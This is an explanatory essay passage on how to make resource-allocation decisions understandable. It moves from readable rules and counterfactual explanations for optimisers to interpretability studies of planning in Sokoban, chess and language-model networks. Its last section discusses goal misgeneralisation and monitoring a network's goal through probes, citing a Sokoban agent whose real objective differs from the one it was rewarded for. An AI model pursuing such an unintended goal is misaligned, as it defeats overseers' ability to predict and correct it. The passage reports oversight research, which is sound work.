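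An unrestricted planner can pick the best action for each state of health separately, but a short tree has to treat all patients on the same leaf alike. The best action for a leaf therefore depends on which patients are likely to end up there, and that depends on earlier decisions. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that, as a result, the best sequence of trees may have to take a patient's history into account. Such rules may be too hard to compute, so their algorithm considers only trees that use the patient's current condition, and it can miss the best sequence. They also model one patient at a time and represent the shortage of ventilators as a penalty, which only approximates the competition between patients.

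They accept these limits because doctors have to apply the rules under stress and the public has to be able to debate them. Age, for example, strongly predicts whether a Covid-19 patient will survive, but ethicists disagree about whether triage should use it. People can debate its use in a particular rule only if they can see whether the rule includes it.

### Rules written as computer programs

Short programs, like trees, can be readable rules. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2025) uses a language model to write mechanisms as short Python programs. In economics, a mechanism is a rule for allocating goods or payments among people who may lie about what they want.

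The researchers write most of the program by hand and leave one function blank, such as the one that decides who wins an auction. The language model fills in the blank. A "fixing" step then alters the result so that nobody can gain by lying, and a simulation scores it, for instance by the money the auction raises. The system saves the functions and includes some of them in the next request, so that the language model can change or combine them. The cycle repeats hundreds of times.

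Bidders in an auction have no reason to lie if raising a winning bid never makes it lose and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. The fixing step sets this price. If the winner's bid is below it, nobody gets the item.

GPT-3.5 Turbo started from a function that always returned zero and took about 200 rounds to find a formula that the economist Roger Myerson published in 1981. The formula fits on one line of code. Stronger models wrote it in one or two rounds, but they recognised the problem and already knew the answer, so their speed is weak evidence of how they would do on a new problem. Better evidence comes from a separate task, redistributing auction payments to the bidders, where the method beat the best rule people had designed by hand.

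Thach, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, use a similar search to decide where to put public facilities such as clinics. The system scores each candidate rule by the average distance people must travel, scaled so that no distance exceeds 1. If someone could gain more than a tiny amount by lying about where they want the clinic, the system adds a penalty of 1 to the score, which effectively eliminates the rule. The system tests only a sample of possible lies, so avoiding the penalty does not prove that a rule is safe from such lies.

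Code on a page can still be hard to understand. Liu and colleagues found that the language model often used functions common in AI, such as the S-shaped sigmoid curve, which can perform well in combination but may not be the best choice for an auction. One of its programs chose the same winners as an ordinary auction with a minimum price of 0.5, yet charged different prices after the fixing step. A reader who looked only at the learned function would have missed the difference in prices. Most citizens can't read Python and would need a translation. Thach and colleagues have the language model describe each rule in a few sentences of English, but the description may not match the code, which was Rudin's original worry about explanations, so somebody has to check it.

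### Proxies and unreadable predictions

A rule can be readable and still measure the wrong thing. Officials could read the cut-offs for youth housing, for example, but they needed data on outcomes to see what was wrong with them. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, criticise this kind of scoring because neither the weights on the answers nor the cut-offs come from data about what housing achieved. When Rahmattalabi and colleagues looked at such data, they found that rental help did most good for young people who scored above 7, although the usual advice directs it to those who score 4 to 7.

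The objective can also be a proxy. Vayanos and colleagues count people who are still housed after a year because their data don't directly show chronic homelessness. The three-line rule from Florida predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Rudin replies that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model. That is true, and people who suspect a cut-off know exactly what to test and change, but someone still has to do the testing.

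A related objection is that a readable rule may rest on predictions from a model nobody can read. The method in *Optimal Policy Trees* (2020) first uses a separate model to estimate how each person would respond to each option, then fits a tree to those estimates. If that model is opaque, people can't fully check why the tree has its branches. They can still apply the tree without the model, so they can at least verify that an office followed its own rule.

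Tang and colleagues, by contrast, use predictions in every decision. Their rule assigns each person to the queue for which the predicted outcome minus a "price" is highest, where the price reflects how much good the same resource could do for someone else. Suppose a person's predicted chance of avoiding homelessness is 0.80 with supportive housing, 0.65 with rental help and 0.50 with services only, and the prices are 0.25, 0.05 and 0. The results are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.50, so the person joins the queue for rental help. Anyone can follow the subtraction, but if the predictions come from an opaque model, the person can't check the most important inputs.

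The obvious remedy is to make the predictions readable as well, as Vayanos and colleagues did with small decision trees. One tree predicts that people who get only basic services will still be housed a year later if they had stable housing recently and have been homeless no more than once. A caseworker could judge whether that rule is plausible.

### Whether readable rules are easier to game

A short public rule shows applicants exactly which answer to change. The housing surveys rely largely on self-reported answers, and under the usual cut-offs one extra point can move a young person from rental help to permanent housing. It would be much harder for applicants to know what to say if a model with hundreds of inputs scored them.

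Rudin answers that if people can game a system, its designers probably built it badly. A good credit score, for example, should rise only when someone becomes more likely to repay, so attempts to raise it would do good. This argument works for credit but less well for housing. A rule that favours people in need rewards applicants for being worse off or seeming so, and nobody wants them to become needier.

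Another answer, from mechanism design, is to choose rules that make honesty the best strategy. Suppose three people want a clinic at points 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 along a road. If the town builds it at the average, 0.47, the third person can pull it closer by claiming to want it at 1.0. If the town builds it at the middle request, 0.4, the same lie changes nothing. The second rule is just as easy to read, and publishing it does no harm. But this depends on people wanting different things, and everyone in the queue wants a flat, so exaggerating one's need can only help.

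A housing office is therefore left with facts it can verify or that applicants can't easily change. Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for serious gaming can help it identify these facts. Leaving out easily faked answers may make the rule less accurate, but an opaque model that relied on them would also lose accuracy once applicants or their advisers worked out which answers helped.

### Whether simplicity hurts disadvantaged people

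Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simple rules can harm the people that readable rules are supposed to protect. They consider a decision-maker who ranks applicants and accepts the top ones, much as the housing office does. A simple rule groups together applicants who differ and gives them all the group's average score. One part of the population is disadvantaged, meaning that fewer of its members have the characteristics that lead to high scores. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for any such simple rule, some more complex rule selects better applicants and also accepts more people from the disadvantaged part of the population.

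Their example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose it has five places and twenty applicants, ten of them disadvantaged, all with identical grades. Six advantaged students and three disadvantaged ones wrote strong essays, and only the essay distinguishes good applicants. The table gives average results for three rules.

| Rule | Strong writers admitted | Disadvantaged students admitted |
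|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and draw lots | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Admit disadvantaged strong writers, then draw lots among everyone else | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Draw lots among all strong writers | 5 | 1.7 |

The second rule beats the first on both measures, as the theorem guarantees. The third uses the essays in the most obvious way and admits fewer disadvantaged students than the lottery. So the theorem shows only that some complex rule would help disadvantaged people, not that more complex rules help them in general. In this example, the rule that helps treats the two groups differently, which an office may be unwilling or unable to do.

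Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simplifying a rule creates a reason to discriminate. A college that reads the essays learns nothing more from an applicant's background. If it stops reading them, background helps predict who writes well, because 60% of the advantaged applicants are strong writers and only 30% of the disadvantaged ones are. A college that cared only about writing would then start to favour the advantaged group.

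These results are a good reason to ask what a short rule leaves out and whom the omission hurts. They don't show how large the harm is, and it may be small if outcomes are so noisy that extra detail hardly improves predictions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also note that their definition of simplicity doesn't cover every way of making a model interpretable.

A better rule may still be short enough to read. The second rule in the table needs only two tests, one for background and one for the essay. Designers of a housing tree could likewise add a branch for disadvantaged people whom the existing tree underrates, if they can identify them. The theorem would also apply to the longer tree if it still grouped different people together, so officials would have to decide when another branch was no longer worth the extra reading.

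## The case for explaining complex planners after the fact

Other researchers think the housing office can keep a complex planner, without shortening its rule, as long as it can explain each decision in terms that the person asking can use. A separate method produces these post-hoc explanations after the planner has given its output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave this view an influential form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's account of their proposal, an organisation can do this by stating the minimum conditions for a different decision, without describing the full logic of its algorithm.

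C could use post-hoc explanations to find out where the predicted gain of 0.38 came from, what would have changed the refusal, and what the office would have given up by deciding differently. Each question needs a different method.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

A feature attribution gives each input, or "feature", a share of the responsibility for an output. One common method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a fair way from game theory to divide a payout that players earn together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains that in SHAP the features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the prediction for one person and the average prediction.

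The calculation starts from the average prediction and reveals the person's features one at a time, recording how much each one moves the expected prediction. The size of each move can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The share of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is a group of features that does not include *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction for a person when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

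Suppose the average predicted gain is 0.30 and the model uses two facts about C: a steady job and regular help from a support worker. The job alone raises the expected prediction to 0.36, the support worker alone raises it to 0.33, and both together raise it to 0.38. Revealing the job first adds 0.06 and revealing it second adds 0.05, so its share is the average, 0.055. By the same method, the support worker's share is 0.025. The two shares add up to 0.08, the difference between C's predicted gain and the average.

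Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of assigning shares to features has three properties. The shares must sum to the prediction, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not shrink if the model changes so that the feature matters more. Calculating the shares exactly involves every possible group of features, and the number of groups grows from four with two features to more than a billion with 30. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The general-purpose version of SHAP therefore approximates the shares by assuming that features are independent and that the model is linear. Housing records don't fit the first assumption well, since people who have been homeless for years are less likely to have a steady job.

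Even exact shares would explain only C's prediction, not the refusal. Both of C's features count in C's favour, but C gets no flat because B's prediction is 0.40. Attribution is more useful for finding errors in the file. If the shares showed that C's job had added nothing, a caseworker could check whether someone had forgotten to record it.

### Finding the smallest change that would alter a decision

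A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to be different. The usual example is a loan applicant who learns that a salary €1,500 higher would have been enough. Wachter and colleagues find such statements by optimisation. In the notation of Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, the method solves

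$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell\big(h(x \oplus \delta),\, y'\big) + \lambda\,\theta(\delta)$$

where *x* is the person's record, δ is a change to it, and *x* ⊕ δ is the record after the change. The model *h* turns that record into an output, and *y′* is the output the person wants. The first term, ℓ, is a penalty for missing *y′*. The second term, θ, is the cost of the change, and λ sets how much that cost matters. If λ is small enough, reaching the desired output takes priority, and the answer is the cheapest change that achieves it.

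When a model's output is smooth, as with many neural networks, software can start from the person's record and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that lowers the total. Tree-based models have no slope to follow, so software often tries many random variations of the record, keeps the best, and varies those again.

Much depends on θ. Many toolkits use a simple distance measure that might treat five extra years of age as an easy change. Designers have to rule out changes that C can't make and decide how hard the others are. The standard method also ignores cause and effect. It might recommend a higher income and leave everything else in the file unchanged, even though the new job that raised C's income might also end C's entitlement to a support worker.

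Artelt and colleagues also discuss "semi-factual" explanations, which state what would *not* have changed the decision. The office might tell C that the decision would have been the same even without rent arrears. This could keep C from spending months paying off the debt for an application that would fail anyway.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish five types of counterfactual in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*. Their example is a program that suggests a day out based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity, and always suggests the beach on a hot day. When the day is hot and the friend likes climbing, one explanation is that the program would have suggested something else if the day hadn't been hot. This identifies the fact that has to change. Another explanation is that it would have suggested the mountains if the day had been mild, which gives a new fact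 that would be enough to change the result.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can have every property people might want. For example, no method can always find an answer made up of new facts and also guarantee that those facts would change the decision whatever else was true of the person. They find that nearly all existing methods produce just one of the five types, which gives changes that would be enough to alter the decision in a particular case. C might prefer to know which facts in the file the refusal depended on, but most software isn't built to answer that.

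### Why a planner needs its own methods

The methods described so far suit models that judge one person at a time. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) argues that optimised plans need their own methods, and notes that few researchers had worked on such methods.

People affected by an optimisation model's decision may want to know what would have changed it. The World Food Programme uses such a model to choose the cheapest mix of foods that meets nutritional needs, and a supplier may want to know what price would have won an order. People in a district without a health centre may want to know how many more residents the district would have needed to get one. In the Netherlands, optimisation helped to assign one of five safety levels to each of 53 areas protected by dikes, and an area's managers may ask what would have earned it a higher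 level.

In each case, the result may depend on somebody else's figures or the size of the budget, so a method that looks only at the person's own record can miss the reason for it. If several plans tie for best, the result can also depend on which one the software happens to return. Describing the calculation step by step wouldn't help, since Kurtz and colleagues think the standard algorithms are too difficult to explain to non-experts.

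### Planning again with the alternative

The simplest way to explain a planner's choice is contrastive explanation, which answers "why this plan and not that one?" by comparing the two. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) describes the approach as "re-model and re-plan". The software turns the user's alternative into a constraint, adds it to a copy of the planning problem, solves the copy, and shows how the new plan differs from the original.

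If C asks why the flat went to B, the new constraint is that C must get a flat. The total then drops from 0.82 to 0.80, or about 2.4%. The office can tell C that housing C would have meant refusing someone else, and that for every 50 such choices, about one fewer person would still be housed a year later. C may find this a poor reason to be refused a flat, but can dispute it.

Sarwar's method also covers questions about timing and order. A user can ask why a plan doesn't replace one action with another, leave an action out, or carry it out before or after a certain time. This would help B in the version of the example where the office holds a flat empty in case E applies. B could ask why the office didn't fill the flat today. If the office had to fill it today, the expected total would fall from 0.895 to 0.82, about 8.4%. The comparison also shows B that the decision depends on assuming an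 even chance that E applies, which B might have reason to doubt.

Sometimes the planner finds no plan that includes the user's alternative. Sarwar works on hybrid systems, such as vehicles and generators, in which separate actions combine with continuous change. For these systems, no procedure can settle in every case whether a plan exists, so a failed search may mean only that the planner missed one. Sarwar therefore adds a separate check that tries to prove no plan exists within set bounds. A housing office has a finite number of possible allocations, so in principle it can always settle whether one of them houses C. But if it stops searching after an hour without finding one, it shouldn't tell C that none exists.

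### Weak, strong and relative counterfactuals

The contrast shows what the office would give up to house C, but it doesn't directly show what would have to change for the planner to choose C. To work that out, someone has to specify which results would satisfy C and which numbers may change. Here, any plan that houses C is acceptable, and only C's predicted gain may change.

Kurtz and colleagues define three kinds of counterfactual for such problems. Let *c* be the list of predicted gains after the change, *X*\*(*c*) the set of plans that are best under those gains, and *F* the set of plans that house C. Let *V* be the original total of 0.82, and α the share of that total the office insists on keeping. Kurtz and colleagues write their definitions for planners that minimise cost, but for one that maximises gain they become:

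$$\begin{aligned}
\text{weak:} \quad & X^*(c) \cap F \neq \varnothing \\
\text{strong:} \quad & X^*(c) \subseteq F \\
\text{relative:} \quad & c \cdot x \ge \alpha V \;\text{ for some permitted plan } x \in F
\end{aligned}$$

The table applies them to C, whose predicted gain is 0.38.

| Counterfactual | What must be true after the change | Predicted gain C would need |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one of the best plans houses C | 0.40 |
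| Strong | Every best plan houses C | Anything above 0.40 |
| Relative, with α = 0.99 | Some plan that houses C keeps at least 99% of the original total | About 0.392 |

At 0.40, C ties with B, so housing A and B is as good as housing A and C, and C might still be refused. C is certain of a flat only above 0.40. There is no smallest number above 0.40, so a strong counterfactual may have no exact minimum, and the office would have to round up to something like 0.401.

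The relative counterfactual is easier to reach because it doesn't require the plan that houses C to be the best. If the office were willing to lose 3% of the total, C would qualify without any change, since 0.80 is 97.6% of 0.82. But this helps C only if the office adopts the slightly worse plan. If it told C to aim for 0.392 and then ran the planner as before, B would still get the flat.

Kurtz and colleagues show how these differences could mislead someone. In a small version of the food problem, the cheapest plan buys only wheat, all from one supplier. A second supplier asks what price cuts would lead the planner to buy at least 100 grams of her beans and 250 grams of her rice. The weak counterfactual cuts the price of beans from 1,434 to 150 and rice from 1,336 to 75. When the researchers made these cuts, the planner still bought the first supplier's wheat, because the two plans now cost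 the same. The relative counterfactual cuts only the second supplier's price for wheat, from 500 to about 29. The planner then buys her wheat and none of her beans or rice. The researchers found no strong counterfactual within two hours.

An office that gives people weak counterfactuals should therefore also publish its rule for breaking ties, such as choosing whoever has waited longest. Kurtz and colleagues suggest something similar for cases where a tie already exists and the smallest necessary change is zero.

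Another difficulty is that nobody can follow the advice "raise your predicted gain to 0.40". The office has to work out which changes in C's life would raise the prediction, so it needs one counterfactual for the planner, to find the target, and another for the prediction model, to find a way to reach it. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* combines these steps by searching directly for changes in the facts behind the predictions, though only for certain kinds of prediction model.

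### How hard these explanations are to compute

Kurtz and colleagues study linear problems, in which quantities such as grams of wheat can take any value. On the full food problem, they found relative counterfactuals in a fraction of a second. Weak ones took up to a minute when only prices could change, but every search reached the one-hour limit when nutritional values could change too. Strong ones were so numerically unstable that the researchers didn't report them.

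Flats are harder to handle because they can't be divided. Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) extend weak and strong counterfactuals to yes-or-no and whole-number decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*. Planning with such decisions is already hard in general, and the researchers prove that finding a counterfactual belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder still, even if only one constraint may change. Roughly, the software has to search through possible changes and solve a new planning problem to test each one.

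They tried their method on 960 cases, each with between 10 and 40 items to choose from, and allowed the numbers to change by up to 5%. They found the smallest change in 668 cases and showed in 250 that no change within the limits would work. The other 42 were still unsettled after ten hours. In one example, the smallest change that brought a rejected item into the plan made three other items less attractive and left the rejected item as it was. The equivalent answer for C would be that B's score should have been lower, which is true, but C can't act on it and it reveals something about B. The office can avoid such answers by allowing only C's own figures to change.

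That restriction also makes the answer to C's question much easier to compute. When C's score adds to the total and nothing else may change, the increase C needs for a tie equals the amount the total would fall if the office housed C now, which is 0.02. One extra run of the planner therefore gives both the contrast and the weak counterfactual. The proofs of difficulty matter more when several numbers or limits may change together, as when a district asks what combination of population and travel times would have won it a health centre.

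*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, October 2026) presents a faster method for these harder questions. The method creates many copies of the planning problem with slightly different numbers and solves each copy twice, once as it stands and once with the desired result forced in. If the two totals match, the altered numbers are a weak counterfactual. The method then trains a decision tree to separate the copies that passed this test from those that failed. It uses the tree to find promising changes close to the original numbers, then tries to make those changes smaller.

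The method uses the tree in place of the planner only during the search. It then tests its answers on the real planning problem, so Rudin's objection to explanations from imitations has little force here. The main risk is that the change it finds is larger than necessary.

On problems with 10 to 40 items, the new method took a median of 21 seconds, compared with 989 for the exact method of Engelhardt and colleagues, and the median size of its changes was only 2.8% larger. These figures cover the 125 cases in which both methods found a counterfactual. The new method found none in 13 other cases that the exact method solved, but it solved two that the exact method didn't. The comparison is imperfect because the new method could change numbers by fractions and the exact method could not. Goerigk and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show that no counterfactual exists, so if it returned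 nothing, the office couldn't honestly tell an applicant that no change would have helped.

The prediction model can be hard to explain too. Artelt and colleagues review proofs that the smallest counterfactual is quick to compute for a decision tree or a single weighted sum, but not, in general, for neural networks or large groups of trees. For several of these harder models with yes-or-no inputs, they prove that no fast method can guarantee an answer close to the best one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. So the models that are easiest to explain afterwards are often ones the office could have published instead. Monotonic models, in which raising an input never lowers the score, are an exception because they can be fairly complex and still allow quick counterfactuals.

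These results concern the worst cases, and Artelt and colleagues point out that approximate answers are often useful. They suggest settling for good counterfactuals rather than the best ones, but accept that some uses may need exact answers and so rule out some models. Housing may be one of those uses, because C may give up if the office tells them to clear £2,000 of debt when £500 would have been enough.

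### What defenders say in its favour

Explaining afterwards is attractive mainly because the planner doesn't have to change. Lundberg and Lee observe that complex models often make the most accurate predictions on large modern datasets, and Goerigk and colleagues say that readable optimisation methods often need simplifications that can make plans worse. If a complex planner would keep more people housed than a short tree, the office can use it and still answer C's questions. Rudin would reply that the short tree usually does just as well. A defender can accept this and still point to cases where the complex planner does better.

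Explanations of this kind can also protect trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues note that organisations have an interest in keeping such information about their algorithms private. A supplier that refused to publish its model could still let the office tell C which changes would have led to a flat. This argument is weaker for a public body, which can make disclosure a condition of the contract. Gaming also remains a worry, since a counterfactual can help a dishonest applicant just as a short public rule can.

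A more persuasive argument is that applicants, caseworkers and councillors need different explanations, and no single readable rule would suit them all. Caseworkers, for example, may want a rough guide to the planner. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) argues that simplified models are useful for teaching trained professionals to predict what a complex system will do and, above all, how it might fail.

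Councillors need explanations that treat the limits as open to change. For them, the most useful counterfactual may be that C would have had a home if there had been three flats instead of two. Engelhardt and colleagues give a similar example from traffic planning, where the smallest change that keeps a route out of the city centre is to reduce the toll on a different road. Councillors can use such counterfactuals to compare possible policies, rather than expecting the person who was refused to make all the changes.

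Kurtz and colleagues also think explanations can help people accept a plan or negotiate a better one. In 2006, Netherlands Railways introduced a timetable designed by optimisation, and its staff objected that their schedules were boring. They accepted the timetable after the planners took this complaint into account and explained the result better. In Boston, an optimised plan for school buses would have saved $12 million a year and cut the share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%. But it would also have changed start times at 85% of schools, and the city dropped it after strong opposition from communities that stood to lose.

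Neither case is good evidence that explanations alone persuade people. The Dutch planners both changed the schedules and explained them. In Boston, many opponents may have understood well how the plan would affect their mornings.

### What the methods take for granted

All these methods explain a plan in terms of the objective the office has already chosen. Suppose D asks for the same comparison as C. Housing D instead of B would cut the total from 0.82 to 0.62, a loss of about 24%. That percentage measures only the loss in predicted gain, so it can make the case for refusing D sound stronger than it is. D might have come top of the list under the rival objective of housing people at greatest risk first. Goerigk and colleagues warn that calling a plan "optimal" can make it seem explained when it isn't, because different models of the same problem can have different optimal plans.

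The methods also rely on the planner's predictions. If the planner underestimated C's gain and so housed the wrong person, the office would still report a loss of 2.4%, because the comparison uses the same mistaken figure. C could challenge that figure if the mistake came from a wrong entry in the file, but this would be much harder if the model had learned to underestimate the gains of people like C.

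Even the list of what is possible comes from the planner. Sarwar describes model reconciliation, a method for cases where the user and the system have different information about a problem. It explains why no plan meets the user's request by correcting what the user believes about the situation. If C thinks there are three flats, for instance, the explanation would be that there are only two. But C may have walked past the third flat that morning and seen that it was empty, in which case the office's records need correcting. If explanations go only from the system to the applicant, C has no way to report this.

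The office could relax some of these assumptions by planning again with a different objective or a different prediction model. If it ranked people by risk, it could show councillors who would gain a flat and who would lose one. Comparing the two plans' totals wouldn't settle the choice, because one would measure predicted gain and the other risk, so the councillors would have to decide which matters more.

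## The case for reading plans inside neural networks

Rerunning a planner shows how a different plan would score on an objective that somebody wrote down. When a neural network has learned its decision rule by reinforcement learning, nobody can be sure that it pursues that objective. Training rewards results, and a network can get the reward by pursuing a slightly different goal, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

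Some researchers hope to deal with this by looking inside the network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that if specialists could identify a network's goal directly, they could monitor it and correct it when it was wrong. A housing office could then keep a complex planner unchanged, and specialists would tell the regulator what the planner was working towards and which later allocations it was preparing for.

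### Probes and interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. A single decision may involve millions of activations, none of them labeled with what it represents.

A probe is a simple model, usually a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict something from the activations. Suppose the housing office's planner were a neural network. Researchers could record its activations on thousands of past days, note which flats it later held empty, and train a probe to predict those flats. If the probe also worked on new days, the activations would contain information about the planner's later decisions. The probe has to be simple because a complex one might compute the answer instead of finding it in the activations. Researchers often train another probe on the raw input, to check that the information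 wasn't just as easy to read there.

But a network can contain information without using it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, but the model isn't planning.

To find out whether a network uses some piece of information, researchers change the activations and watch what happens. If *h* is the list of activations and *p* the probe's list of weights, the probe's reading is *h* · *p*. The smallest change that raises this reading to a chosen level α is

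$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\; p$$

If raising the "hold this flat" reading makes the planner hold a flat it would otherwise have filled, the planner evidently uses that information. Another intervention, activation patching, replaces some of the planner's activations with activations from a run on a different input.

### Finding a plan in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes around a small walled grid onto four target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

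The most closely studied network has 1.29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. It is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one step to the next. Training rewarded it for getting boxes onto targets and finishing the puzzle, and penalized it slightly for every step. It was not given a model of what its moves would do.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a network of this design. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would next step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted which way the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

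The researchers then built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They tried to make the network take the long route by adding the probes' directions to its activations. This worked in 90% to 99% of cases for the player's route and 56% to 81% for a box's, depending on the layer they changed. Random changes of similar size worked no more than 34% of the time on average.

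Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on much harder puzzles. The table gives each probe's F1 score, which penalises both false predictions and missed ones and is 100 for a perfect probe. It also shows how often an intervention based on that probe changed the network's behaviour as intended.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked, on average | Interventions that worked, best case |
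|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For boxes, the best case counts a success if the researchers could redirect the box in at least one way that didn't obviously ruin the puzzle. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The probe for the next box was also fairly accurate, but changing what it read had little effect, so accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to what the network used.

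The box probe also helped explain an apparent fault. Early in a puzzle, the network often walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step carried a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When they made the network wait six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. The network had apparently been circling to gain time for more computation, which an auditor who saw only its moves could easily have missed.

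### How the network builds and corrects a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, shows that much of the plan can be read without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, each with one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected them all and found 59 that store future moves. In one of these grids, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right.

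Wiping the longer-term memory in those 59 grids reduced the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Editing the grids for box and player movements changed the next move as intended 88.1% of the time.

The network's weights show how it builds a route:

1. It marks squares beside the boxes and targets as the beginnings of possible routes.
2. It extends these routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
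3. When a route runs into a wall, a negative number appears there and spreads back along the route, erasing it so that another can grow.
4. When two routes compete for the same box, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

The researchers tested the third step by making the negative numbers positive. In the grids for distant moves, this stopped the network from erasing the neighbouring part of the route in 85.1% of cases, compared with 48.9% in the grids for imminent moves.

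They also used what they had learned to repair a failure. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 grids, and on much larger ones the numbers marking a route faded before the route was complete. It could solve one puzzle at 20 by 20 but not at 40 by 40. The researchers strengthened the weights that maintain the plan, and the network solved the 40 by 40 version without retraining. According to their appendix, multiplying the weights by 1.2 worked and 1.4 left the network stuck in a loop, but the main text gives 1.4 as the multiplier that worked. This was one specially built puzzle, and the network still failed on some other large ones.

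Their finding about the network's goal matters more for oversight. They concluded that the network favours the route it can finish planning soonest, although training penalised every step and one would expect it to choose the shortest. The two are usually the same, but only because routes grow one square at a time. To test this, the researchers set up a puzzle with a route of 13 squares and another of 7, and filled in most of each so that both had two squares left. The network took the longer one. An official who described it as minimising steps would predict its moves correctly almost every time but be wrong about its goal.

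Even this account has gaps. The researchers couldn't label 21 of the 96 grids, and they don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen route for no reason they can find. They found similar structures in four other networks of the same design, but studied no other design or game. The 2024 study tentatively concluded that the network didn't choose between plans by comparing their values, but the later one found a mechanism that selects between competing routes in a way somewhat like such a comparison.

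### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network has 109 million parameters, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban network. In difficult puzzles that the network solved, a probe could read with 92% accuracy the move it should make after its opponent's reply.

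The researchers tested this by activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, and copied the activations for one square from the altered board to the original. When they chose the square where the later move would land, the average effect was large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching most other squares had a much smaller effect. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this varies greatly with the position.

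An auditor who finds such a mechanism still doesn't know what the network will do. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer but finally output a different one. Its look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer play, and most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice. When the researchers made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

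### Planning ahead in language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes finds possible rhymes before it begins a line, even though language models write only one word (or part of a word) at a time. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they inserted a word of their own choosing into the activations, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time.

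*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that planned words were found in only about half of the poems studied, and that its method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried.

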